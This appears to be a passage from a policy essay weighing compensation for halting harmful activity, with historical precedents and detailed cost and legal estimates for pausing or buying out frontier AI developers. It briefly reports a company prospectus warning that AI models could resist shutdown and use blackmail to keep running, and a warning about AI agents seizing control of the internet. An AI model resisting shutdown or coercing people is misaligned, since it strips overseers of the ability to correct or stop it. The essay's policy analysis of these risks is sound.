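The case for the British payment is that it ended slavery sooner. Slave owners and their creditors had allies in Parliament, and Anson and Bennett call the money part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. If refusing to pay had delayed abolition by a year, more than 800,000 people would have spent another year in slavery. Nobody can know how long the delay would have been. The owners' position had weakened after a large slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and the reform of Parliament in 1832, so a firmer government might have paid less.

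The American Anti-Slavery Society, which William Lloyd Garrison helped to found in December 1833, rejected compensation for slaveholders in its founding declaration. Its members held that nobody can own a human being, so emancipation would take nothing that belonged to the master, and paying him would concede that principle. They argued that if anyone deserved compensation, it was the slaves. They also argued that free workers would be worth more to planters than slaves had been. If so, stopping would have cost the planters little.

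One position is about whether a wrongdoer is owed payment, and the other is about whether to pay him. A family owes a kidnapper nothing but may be right to pay him, and the police may be right to take the money back afterwards. Similarly, one can deny that the slave owners were entitled to compensation and still think Parliament should have paid them, because whether to pay depends on what would have happened otherwise.

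Parliament, however, presented the £20 million as compensation for a lost right, not as a ransom. The preamble in the Irish Statute Book's *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* provides "reasonable Compensation" to people losing "their Right to such Services". Treating the owners as the ones losing something made it natural to give them more unpaid labour as well as cash, and to give the people they had enslaved nothing. A defender could reply that the apprenticeship was also needed to win the votes. But the victims had to supply that labour themselves, while taxpayers supplied the cash, so the victims were not yet free.

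People still argue over how to describe Britain's compensation to slave owners. An essay published by IBW21, an American organisation concerned with black communities, criticises a British Treasury message telling taxpayers that they had helped "to buy freedom for all slaves in the Empire". The Treasury said that the £20 million payment was 40% of the national budget and that the country finished repaying the loan for it only in 2015. The essay objects that generations of taxpayers had in fact been financing a payment to slave owners.

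A government that no longer needs slave owners' consent can refuse to pay them. After the North won the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment (1868) voided every claim for the loss of a slave. But the war killed at least 600,000 soldiers, so this example hardly shows that a government can refuse to pay without heavy losses.

### Freezing North Korea's reactors

In October 1994 North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, agreeing to curb its dangerous nuclear programme in return for energy aid. Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* (1994) reproduces the terms. North Korea would freeze a small working reactor, the plant that extracted plutonium from its fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor the freeze. In return, an international consortium would build two reactors less useful for making weapons,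 with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. It would dismantle the frozen plants only when the new reactors were finished.

American officials described the oil as compensation for lost energy, which sounds like a stopping cost. The new reactors, though, would generate about 2,000 megawatts, nearly eight times the 255 megawatts of the three reactors North Korea was giving up. North Korea had also already promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it already owed much of what it sold.

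In 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015), the nuclear policy scholar Jeffrey Lewis gives the amounts of plutonium the freeze held back. The stored spent fuel contained 20 to 28 kilograms, the small reactor could make about 6 kilograms a year, and the two unfinished reactors could have made about 275 kilograms a year. American analysts estimated that 8.3 to 8.5 kilograms was enough for one bomb, possibly two. If the small reactor had run steadily over the eight years of the freeze, it and the stored fuel alone would have yielded enough for at least eight bombs.

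The buyers were unreliable. Their consortium, KEDO, depended partly on money from the U.S. Congress, which had reservations about the deal. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), testimony by the American government's auditors, puts deliveries by July 1999 at 1.9 million tons of oil costing about $222 million, but describes shipments in the first three years as irregular because KEDO often lacked funds. GAO also mentions allegations that North Korea had diverted some of the oil, for example by reselling it abroad. *Senate Hearing 105-652* records that KEDO was $47 million in debt and that North Korea had begun maintenance work on its idle plutonium plant. In all, the United States gave KEDO about $404 million, according to *Congress' Role in U.S. Assistance to North Korea*.

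The agreement collapsed after October 2002, when an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials with evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium, which, like plutonium, can be used to make a bomb. The United States stopped the oil shipments the next month. North Korea then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel, restarted the reactor and tested a bomb in 2006. KEDO never finished the new reactors.

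President George W. Bush blamed North Korea. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, American officials held that enrichment broke the spirit and the letter of the agreement. They had good grounds, because North Korea had promised to take steps to carry out its 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both countries renounced enrichment.

Leon Sigal, a writer on Korean diplomacy, emphasises that the United States delivered oil late and did not end hostile relations as it had promised. North Korea threatened in 1997 to break the agreement and, by the American government's own account, began acquiring centrifuges for enrichment in 1998. That order of events fits both Sigal's view that North Korea was retaliating and Lewis's view that it was giving itself a second route to weapons. Lewis nevertheless thinks the agreement was good, because North Korea largely kept its promises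 about plutonium, and he asks why the United States should have answered one violation by releasing North Korea from those promises. He quotes John Bolton, a Bush administration official, who called the enrichment intelligence the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the agreement.

Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000, enough material for 4 to 6 in 2008, and enough for about 45 in 2020. They call all these estimates highly uncertain. The figures make it hard to argue that the payment achieved nothing, but they do not prove that the freeze would have lasted if the United States had kept to it, and enrichment might have produced bombs anyway.

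The agreement was weak because it froze the danger without removing it. North Korea kept the reactors and the spent fuel, so it could punish the United States by resuming its nuclear program within months, and the United States could punish North Korea by stopping the oil at any time. The United States would have had less to fear when the deal broke down if it had paid more at the start and taken the spent fuel out of the country.

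### Was it blackmail?

Critics accused President Bill Clinton of yielding to blackmail when he made the Agreed Framework with North Korea. History News Network's *Did the United States Break the Agreed Framework?* responds that a man who menaces you with a baseball bat and demands your wallet is a blackmailer, but a man who hands you the bat and suggests a game is not. This comparison is too kind to North Korea, which kept its plutonium facilities, though it froze them and let inspectors monitor the freeze.

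North Korea does not fit neatly into the table of actors either. It began its reactor programme years before anyone offered to pay it to stop, so it did not build the reactors in order to be paid for giving them up. But the Arms Control Association's *Hinge Points* describes Hecker's view that North Korea has always followed two tracks, building weapons for security while being prepared to negotiate them away for economic and security gains.

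In 2007 the Bush administration made a similar deal, offering energy aid in return for halting the same reactor. In the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea pact marks major shift for Bush*, Bruce Klingner of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, warned that the deal sent an accommodating signal to Iran and any other country that wanted nuclear weapons. A payment that is worthwhile on its own can become a loss if it encourages more threats. If paying 10 averts a harm of 50, the buyer saves 40. But if the payment persuades five more people to make the same threat and collect 10 each, he pays 60 in all and would have done better to suffer the first harm. Refusing to pay is better only if the buyer can refuse credibly and refusal would deter the others. Few governments can build a reactor just to be paid for closing it, so the risk is smaller than with a threat that anybody can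 copy.

### Climate change without sacrifice

In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher and economist John Broome proposes paying for cuts in greenhouse gases in a way that resembles a buyout of everyone now alive. He starts from the economist's point that emissions are inefficient because emitters do not pay for the harm they cause. An inefficiency means that some people could be made better off without making anyone worse off.

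Suppose burning some fuel is worth 10 to people today and will do harm of 30 to a later generation. If people today leave the fuel in the ground, they lose 10, but they can make up the loss by consuming 10 more of something else and leaving that much less to the later generation, for instance by investing less or by borrowing. The later generation inherits 10 less but avoids harm of 30, so it gains 20, and nobody makes a sacrifice. Broome and the economist Duncan Foley later proposed a World Climate Bank that would issue bonds to finance the change, leaving future taxpayers to service the debt.

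Broome accepts that paying emitters to stop is unjust. Emitters harm others and ought to stop at their own expense, and he thinks it would be better if they did. But governments had spent decades asking for sacrifices without getting them, and he prefers an unjust solution to continued warming.

The climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner calls this kind of arrangement extortion. In a 2017 article in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy, he warns the present generation against becoming a "climate mafia" that masquerades as Robin Hood. Such a generation would demand that future people pay it not to ruin their climate, with the excuse that they will be richer and so taking from them is fair redistribution.

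By Nozick's test, the charge of extortion fails, because people who burn fuel to heat their homes and travel would do so even if nobody could pay them to stop. They do wrong for their own reasons, which makes them more like the slave owners than the racketeer. Gardiner's objection is strongest on rights. If future people have a right not to suffer this harm, charging them to avoid it makes them buy what is already theirs. Broome can accept that and still recommend the deal, as one could reject the slave owners' claim and still vote for the £20 million. But British taxpayers paid the slave owners, whereas under Broome's plan the victims would pay.

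The emitters could also overcharge. In the example, future people gain from any payment below 30, while the emitters lose only 10. A court applying rule four would limit the payment to 10, but future people have no court and cannot bargain. The generation that receives the money therefore decides how much it needs. It could borrow 25, call that compensation, and truthfully say that its descendants were better off than if it had done nothing about the climate.

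## What it would cost to buy out frontier AI development

Under Broome's plan, the people receiving the money would also set the price. A government that paid AI companies to stop would first have to decide what it was buying, but it could at least check the companies' claims against published accounts and, for Anthropic, a share price.

A frontier AI developer uses its computing power, or compute, mainly to train new models, run the experiments that lead to them, and run finished models for customers, which is called inference. People who want a halt mostly fear future models, while the companies earn their money from existing ones. A halt could therefore close the companies, permanently end the training of more capable models, or suspend it for a fixed time while existing products stay on sale.

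### Four ways to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" AI research, which AI systems increasingly do themselves. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from a group that forecasts AI development, responded with four options:

- a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers or leave it idle
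- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the companies publish, which would leave 5% for making models more capable
- a rule that companies may use AI models for AI research only if those models finished training at least nine months earlier
- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance per month of human extinction or permanent loss of control, with outside assessors making the estimates

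The pause ends a company's research but lets it earn what it can from existing models. The safety minimum requires it to use a quarter of its compute for work it must share with its rivals. The nine-month rule lets it use its compute as it likes but slows its researchers. The risk ceiling costs it little if the assessors think its plans are safe, but may cost it as much as a pause if they do not.

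None of the options closes a company, and the minimum share of compute for customers is partly meant to let companies keep earning. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A 70% minimum would more than double the customers' share. Anthropic told investors that customers want more compute than it has, so it could probably sell much of the extra capacity, though perhaps at lower prices.

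The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also proposes redirecting resources if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold agreed in advance. The government would then encourage companies to move researchers and compute into new products or safety work. The institute does not think the present state of AI justifies this.

Customers also lose something when research slows. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. In the model, it takes 18 months at full speed to go from AI that automates the engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, which offers them as illustrative judgments.

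If the regulator takes extra safety compute from customers, they get less service now, but new models arrive on time. If it takes the compute from research, customers keep their service but wait longer for better models and for the compute that research would release when it finished. Gan finds that customers lose less when the compute comes from research, unless they would receive more than about 64% of the compute at the end. If customers supply the compute by giving up 11.5% of their services over the period, or about 2.1 months' worth, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%.

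If sales are a fair measure of the value of those services, 2.1 months of them at Anthropic's most recent sales rate are worth about $12 billion, which is small compared with the price of the company.

### What the companies are worth

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) reports that the price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' stock options and restricted shares.

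Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* puts the company's value that day at about $1.63 trillion, which evidently leaves out options and restricted shares. A buyer would have to pay for those too, which brings the value to about $2.2 trillion. With them included, the price of buying Anthropic rose by about $870 billion in eight days.

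Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). If a government used the May valuation to keep rumours of a buyout from raising the price, it would offer less than half of what the shares cost in December.

OpenAI has no share price, so its value has to be estimated from its fundraising. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and some analysts expected it to settle for less, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. Together the two companies would cost about $3.45 trillion.

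That leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which develop AI inside much larger businesses, and xAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. These AI divisions have no publicly traded shares of their own. To price Google's, a valuer would have to separate the value of its models from that of the search engine, advertising and cloud services that use them. Google would have a financial incentive to attribute as much of that value as possible to the models.

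Nearly all of the $3.45 trillion depends on profits that the two companies have not yet made. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one recent quarter, but it forecasts that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. A valuer would award almost nothing based on past profits but trillions based on the forecasts, a far wider gap than the one between RWE and Greenpeace.

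Refunding investors would cost much less than paying the market value. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, and Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from its share sale. Together these come to $201 billion, or 6% of the market value, although earlier investors would also want their money back.

### Contracts that outlast a halt

A government that bought every share in Anthropic would also take on its commitments to suppliers. The company expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which draws on a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September. About 80% of that spending was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

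| Partner | Commitment | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely not |
| Google | $111.1 billion | No, it owes any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No, similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not stated |

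The first four rows add up to about $414 billion, which is the 80%.

The current total may be higher, but Anthropic redacted it in the prospectus it published on 26 October. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion mixes firm commitments with possible spending and is not comparable with the $518 billion.

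The share price does not include the cost of leaving these compute contracts. Suppose investors expect a company to receive 300 in revenue and pay 200 for compute, so its shares are worth 100. If a halt ends the revenue but the contracts still bind, the total loss is 300. The shareholders can lose only their 100, and the suppliers lose the other 200 unless someone else rents the machines. Compensating only the shareholders would therefore leave up to two thirds of the loss unpaid.

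Suppliers' losses depend on how many developers stop. If one developer closes, its rivals will probably take over the machines. If every developer has to stop training at once, the suppliers have to find customers who want the machines for running existing models. Anthropic warned investors that it might end up holding infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

The contracts also limit what a company can do without compensation. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a forum post, argues that the most safety-conscious company should close, or spend its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money runs out. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, so the $79.4 billion from the share sale would cover less than one year.

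### The price of each kind of halt

Closing both companies would cost about $3.45 trillion, plus at least some of the $414 billion. Letting them keep selling existing models but not train more capable ones would save less than one might expect.

Anthropic's sales from July to September came to about $16.9 billion, or $68 billion a year. In the first half of 2026 it kept 66 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for customers' compute, partners' fees and marketing. At that rate, it would have about $45 billion a year left before staff costs and taxes. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth about $450 billion if it lasts forever and about $110 billion if it lasts three years. Anthropic's shares are worth $2.2 trillion, so its owners would lose 80% to 95% of their investment if it stopped development and only sold its existing models. If it doubled its sales by moving its research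 chips to customers, the 80% loss would fall to about 60%. The loss would still be large because most of the share price is for models that nobody has built yet.

A timed pause is much cheaper, because it postpones future profits instead of ending them. A profit that arrives a year late is worth about 9% less at the same discount rate, so a one-year pause would cost the owners of both companies about $315 billion. The figure may be lower, since existing products would still earn money. The cost could be higher for a company that paused alone and lost customers to a rival, which is one reason to pause all the companies together.

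Anthropic has already delayed some work without being paid to. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. By the same arithmetic, six weeks would cost its owners up to $24 billion, or about 1% of the company's value. The shares reached a record high two days after the report, but they were already rising, so this is weak evidence that investors did not find the delay very costly.

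Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also promised to pace training for as long as it takes to be confident that its systems are safe. If he means it, a government that paid Anthropic to pause would, like the buyers of many carbon credits, be paying partly for something the company would have done anyway.

### A break-even sum

A halt is worth one of these prices if it reduces the risk by at least that price divided by the value of the lives at risk.

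American regulators use a figure of around $10 million per life when they assess safety rules. The figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying values her life at $10 million in this sense. At that value, the lives of the roughly 340 million people in the United States are worth about $3,400 trillion. A price of $3.4 trillion for both companies is 0.1% of that, so buying them is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everybody in the country by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. The price comes to about $10,000 per resident.

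| What the payment covers | Price (arithmetic) | Smallest reduction that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of OpenAI's 2026 funding and Anthropic's share sale | $201 billion | 0.006 points |
| One-year pause by both companies | $315 billion | 0.009 points |
| Permanent end to training, if OpenAI loses the same share as Anthropic | $2.1 to $3.3 trillion | 0.06 to 0.10 points |
| Purchase of both companies | $3.45 trillion | 0.10 points |
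| Purchase plus Anthropic's four binding contracts | $3.86 trillion | 0.11 points |

These thresholds are far below some estimates of the risk. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, though he did not mean only that everyone dies. For someone who puts the chance of extinction that high, the purchase is worthwhile if it removes 1/250 of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 should pay no more than $34 billion to remove all of it. Doubling the price only doubles the threshold, while estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thousands, so the decision depends mainly on whose estimate one believes, as with the pathogen laboratory.

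This calculation treats the purchase price as the cost to society, but the payment is only a transfer. If raising each tax dollar costs society another 20 cents, buying both companies would cost society about $690 billion, plus the value of the lost services and idle machines.

It also ignores the benefits of better AI. Amodei often mentions that his father died of a disease that later became curable, and he hopes AI will bring such cures sooner. If a halt delayed cures that would have saved 100,000 American lives, the necessary reduction in risk would rise by about 0.03 percentage points.

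The calculation leaves out people abroad. Valuing all 8.2 billion people alive at $10 million each would cut the threshold from 0.1 points to about 0.004, and counting future generations would cut it further. The $10 million figure may also be too low for future years. Gan's survey of earlier work describes a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones in which a society should put more of its resources into safety as it grows richer, if extra consumption adds less and less to well-being.

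The largest omission is the chance that a halt does nothing for safety. If a halt has a 1 in 10 chance of working, it has to lower the risk by a full percentage point when it does work. Buying two companies would leave Google, Meta, xAI and foreign developers in business. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies. In the model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

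A pause also has to give safety researchers the resources to make progress. In Gan's model, slowing down helps because they learn more before each new level of capability arrives. If they learned nothing, the extra months spent with dangerous systems would add risk. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause gives all compute to customers and none to safety researchers. The group would like to reserve a share for safety but thinks inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from the research the pause forbids.

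### Who would pay

Buying both companies would cost $3.45 trillion, or roughly half of what the US government spends in a year. That is a larger share of the budget than Britain spent on its payment to slave owners. A group of countries could split the cost, although each would be tempted to free ride. Divided among everyone alive, it comes to about $420 per person.

The industry could pay instead. Jones wrote a 2025 paper on how much to spend to reduce the risk from AI. Gan reports that on its last page Jones asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should fund safety research. Such a tax is better suited to funding ongoing research than a buyout, because a halt would reduce demand for chips and therefore tax revenue. The tax would also lower developers' expected profits, so a government could buy them out for less, and their shareholders would in effect be paying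 part of their own compensation.

A slowdown that binds every company might not require any payment. In Gan's model, three companies race through the dangerous period in 18 months, because each gains from arriving first and bears only part of the danger it adds. The common rule that is best for the companies stretches the period to 69 months. All three would gain from that rule, since a catastrophe would destroy what they are competing for, so the stopping cost of a common slowdown is negative. But the model assumes that the companies are identical and accept the same estimate of the danger. A company that is far ahead, or that thinks the danger is small, would see the rule as a loss. The model also leaves out customers.

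Nobody seems to have proposed paying frontier AI developers to stop. The closest proposal is from the Institute for Progress, which says that plans for redirecting research should preserve the companies' commercial viability and suggests government contracts that could subsidise compute for their safety teams. Those contracts would pay for safety work, and a company could accept one while its other researchers carried on as before.

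Others would put the cost on the companies and their suppliers. An opinion piece on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, calls for federal licences for frontier developers and a power to pause training "that no take-or-pay contract can override". Take-or-pay contracts oblige buyers to pay for capacity even if they don't use it. Overriding these contracts would make a pause cheaper for Anthropic, but Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom would lose the income and could ask for compensation too.

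### Public shares in AI companies

Some American officials have discussed giving the public a share of AI companies' value. In June 2026 Semafor reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, favoured using shares in the companies to start Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred something like a sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI had first suggested the idea in 2025, while executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5% stake for American sovereign funds.

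A 5% public stake in Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $172 billion at December's valuations. If the government closed both companies without compensation, the public would lose that amount. If it paid full compensation, it would pay 5% of the money to itself, reducing its net bill from $3.45 trillion to about $3.28 trillion.

It also gives more people a reason to oppose any halt. Common Dreams makes this objection to Anthropic's share sale, which it wanted Congress to postpone. Once tens of millions of households own the shares through pension and index funds, they have money at stake in any proposal to slow the company down. Children's accounts would give the same stake to families that own no other shares. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, does not expect AI companies to pay ordinary dividends for a very long time. Until they do, the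 accounts would gain only if the share price rose, and ending training could wipe out most of that price.

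## Whether an AI buyout would be owed and whether it would hold

These prices matter only if a government decides to pay. It could instead forbid further training without compensation, or let the companies carry on and make them pay for any harm they cause.

Making AI companies pay for harm afterwards cannot work if an AI system kills everybody, because nobody would be left to sue. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for a harm once it has happened. Compulsory insurance would not help either, because an insurer has no reason to charge for a risk that would leave nobody to make a claim.

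A government could charge the companies in advance. At the value of life used earlier, a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean a charge of $34 billion a year, about half of Anthropic's annual sales at their latest rate. At 1 in 1,000, the charge would be $3.4 trillion a year, which no company could pay, so it would amount to a ban. Damages can still deter smaller accidents, but people who fear extinction have to choose whether to halt the companies with compensation or without it.

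### The developers' claim

Training a frontier model is legal in the United States, and the federal government has encouraged it. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Trump administration used Executive Order 14409 to reject "overly burdensome" regulation and rule out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. A company that signed a ten-year computing contract under that policy can argue that the government led it to expect no halt. The German nuclear companies had a stronger claim, because parliament had allotted them a fixed amount of electricity to generate. An executive order makes no such allotment, and the next president can cancel it.

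Investors have also relied on the law, though with less money than the share price suggests. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi's review of the company's prospectus. It had therefore used up only about $9.4 billion of its investors' money. If a halt had come then, Anthropic could have refunded most of what it had raised without taxpayers' help, provided its suppliers did not claim the cash first. People who bought shares from earlier investors would have lost more, but their money had gone to the sellers, not Anthropic.

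The suppliers might well have claimed the payment. Anthropic's commitment to xAI, up to $84.5 billion in the draft prospectus, had grown by October to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If Anthropic can still leave on 90 days' notice, doing so would cost about $9 billion. The contracts with Google and Amazon have no such exit. A reliance claim is therefore mostly about computing contracts, and much of any payment would go to some of the richest companies in the world.

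Developers can also point to their users, who would lose something if better models never came. But paying shareholders would not compensate those users, and a halt to training would leave existing models on sale.

### What the companies told their investors

The companies' own warnings count against them. Nearly a third of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October prospectus concern risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that models could resist shutdown and might use blackmail to keep running. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* adds that AI might progress faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard it, and that a serious incident at any developer could bring "sweeping regulatory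 responses".

According to Boston 25 News, Dario Amodei warned in September that AI able to direct enough agents to seize control of the internet might be only six to twelve months away. He also wrote that month that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Other developers cannot claim they had not heard of the danger. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

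A prospectus is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly because warned investors find it harder to sue. The warning about existential risk also applied particularly to systems that people misuse or weaponise, or that act with great autonomy. Thezvi thinks Anthropic instead played down the danger to look like a normal company.

The prospectus is good evidence that investors had notice that regulators might intervene. Anyone who paid $83 for a share in November could have read the warning, and presumably paid less because of it. That buyer is in the same position as somebody who invests while a ban is being publicly discussed. A valuer who deducted the uninsured risk, using a probability anywhere near Amodei's 25% chance of things going very badly, would find no value left to compensate.

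A good objection to using the warnings this way is that it would teach chief executives to say nothing, since speaking frankly could lose their companies compensation. The public needs those warnings. A government can avoid the problem by asking what any developer could have known instead of what each one admitted. Anthropic's rivals could read its prospectus, so they would have the same notice and get the same treatment.

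On these facts, the developers can fairly claim little more than the money they spent in good faith and cannot recover. For Anthropic in mid-2026, that was under $10 billion plus the cost of leaving its contracts, compared with a market value of $2.2 trillion in December.

### A moratorium in an American court

A court might still award more than fairness requires. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is an example of a law a judge might have to consider. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such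 a system, or deploy one they had not already released. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that violators could forfeit assets and intellectual property. Neither of the two accounts consulted here mentions compensation for companies that obey the bill.

Under the *Penn Central* test, the size of the loss would favor the companies, since Anthropic's owners would lose 80% to 95% of their investment if it permanently stopped training. But Hadacheck received nothing when his land lost more than 92% of its value. The companies' warnings also weaken their claim that they expected no interference. A temporary pause is even easier to defend, as the Lake Tahoe decision showed.

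AI companies' best claim to compensation concerns a model that is finished but not released. Musser (2026), a law student, explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can be a trade secret, and that the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as private property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A company that could neither sell nor fine-tune a new model would get nothing from it during the pause, and competitors' products might have made it obsolete by the time the pause ended. Courts have not settled whether the rule requiring compensation for a total loss of value covers anything except land. In a case about tobacco formulas, two federal judges agreed that a disclosure law was unconstitutional but disagreed on this point.

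The nearest precedent for an AI halt is a nuclear plant that never opened. Allied-General Nuclear Services had built a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, to reprocess spent reactor fuel, which separates out plutonium. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter, worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely. He added that Barnwell would get neither federal encouragement nor funding (*NL Industries, Inc. v. United States*), and the government stopped licensing such plants. The owners claimed $500 million (Yannello, *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*) and lost. In a later brief, the Justice Department (1988) argued that regulators had not occupied, used or taken possession of the plant, but had only declined to give it an operating licence.

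A second company, NL Industries, lost more indirectly. It had built a costly fleet to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, and the fleet became useless when the plant could not open. In *Nl Industries, Inc., Plaintiff-appellant, v. the United States, Defendant-appellee* (Nichols, 1988), the appeal court rejected its claim, describing the company's business as frustrated by the loss of a customer. Google, Amazon and Broadcom would be in much the same position if a moratorium stopped Anthropic from using their machines for training, although they could rent out the machines more easily than NL could find other work for its fleet.

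AI companies would have a stronger claim to compensation than Barnwell's owners in one respect, because nobody needs a licence to train a model in the United States. A reprocessing plant always needed one, so Barnwell's owners built it knowing that regulators could refuse. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise regulators to define exactly what "entitlement" a developer has and when it begins. Their concern is fair procedure, but if Congress passed a licensing law for large models well before any halt, it would also weaken later claims for compensation.

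Mark and Scher name three main legal risks for AI regulation, which are free speech, the limits on what agencies may do without Congress, and due process. They do not include compensation. They think courts would probably accept a licensing scheme but would be suspicious of an order classifying AI research as secret, since it would stop people from publishing. Paying a company does not make a restriction on speech constitutional. A negotiated buyout might avoid a free speech challenge, because companies can give up their lawsuits in exchange for money, as the German energy companies did.

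How much a government would owe AI companies for stopping them depends more on how it stops them than on how much they lose. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that a separate proposal to seize half the stock of AI companies would be a taking. His case is strong because the state would acquire the shares. At December's valuations, half of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost the government more than $1.7 trillion, while a ban on training might cost it nothing, even if shareholders lost about as much.

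Musser recommends that legislators writing disclosure laws set up a process for claiming compensation, and this advice would suit a moratorium as well. Judges struck down the tobacco law partly because it had no such process. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a scheme that sent disputes over value to arbitration first. A halt with an arbitration panel attached could begin at once, and the parties could argue about the price while it was in force. Musser also notes that the government sometimes owes nothing for property it takes in an emergency, though nobody has tested how far that reaches with AI.

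### Nineteen days in June

The United States has already stopped a frontier developer from selling its best products. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter forbidding any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, to use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter under a 2018 law on exports of emerging technologies, and Anthropic would need a licence for each exception. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

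Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, and that other public models could do the same things. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

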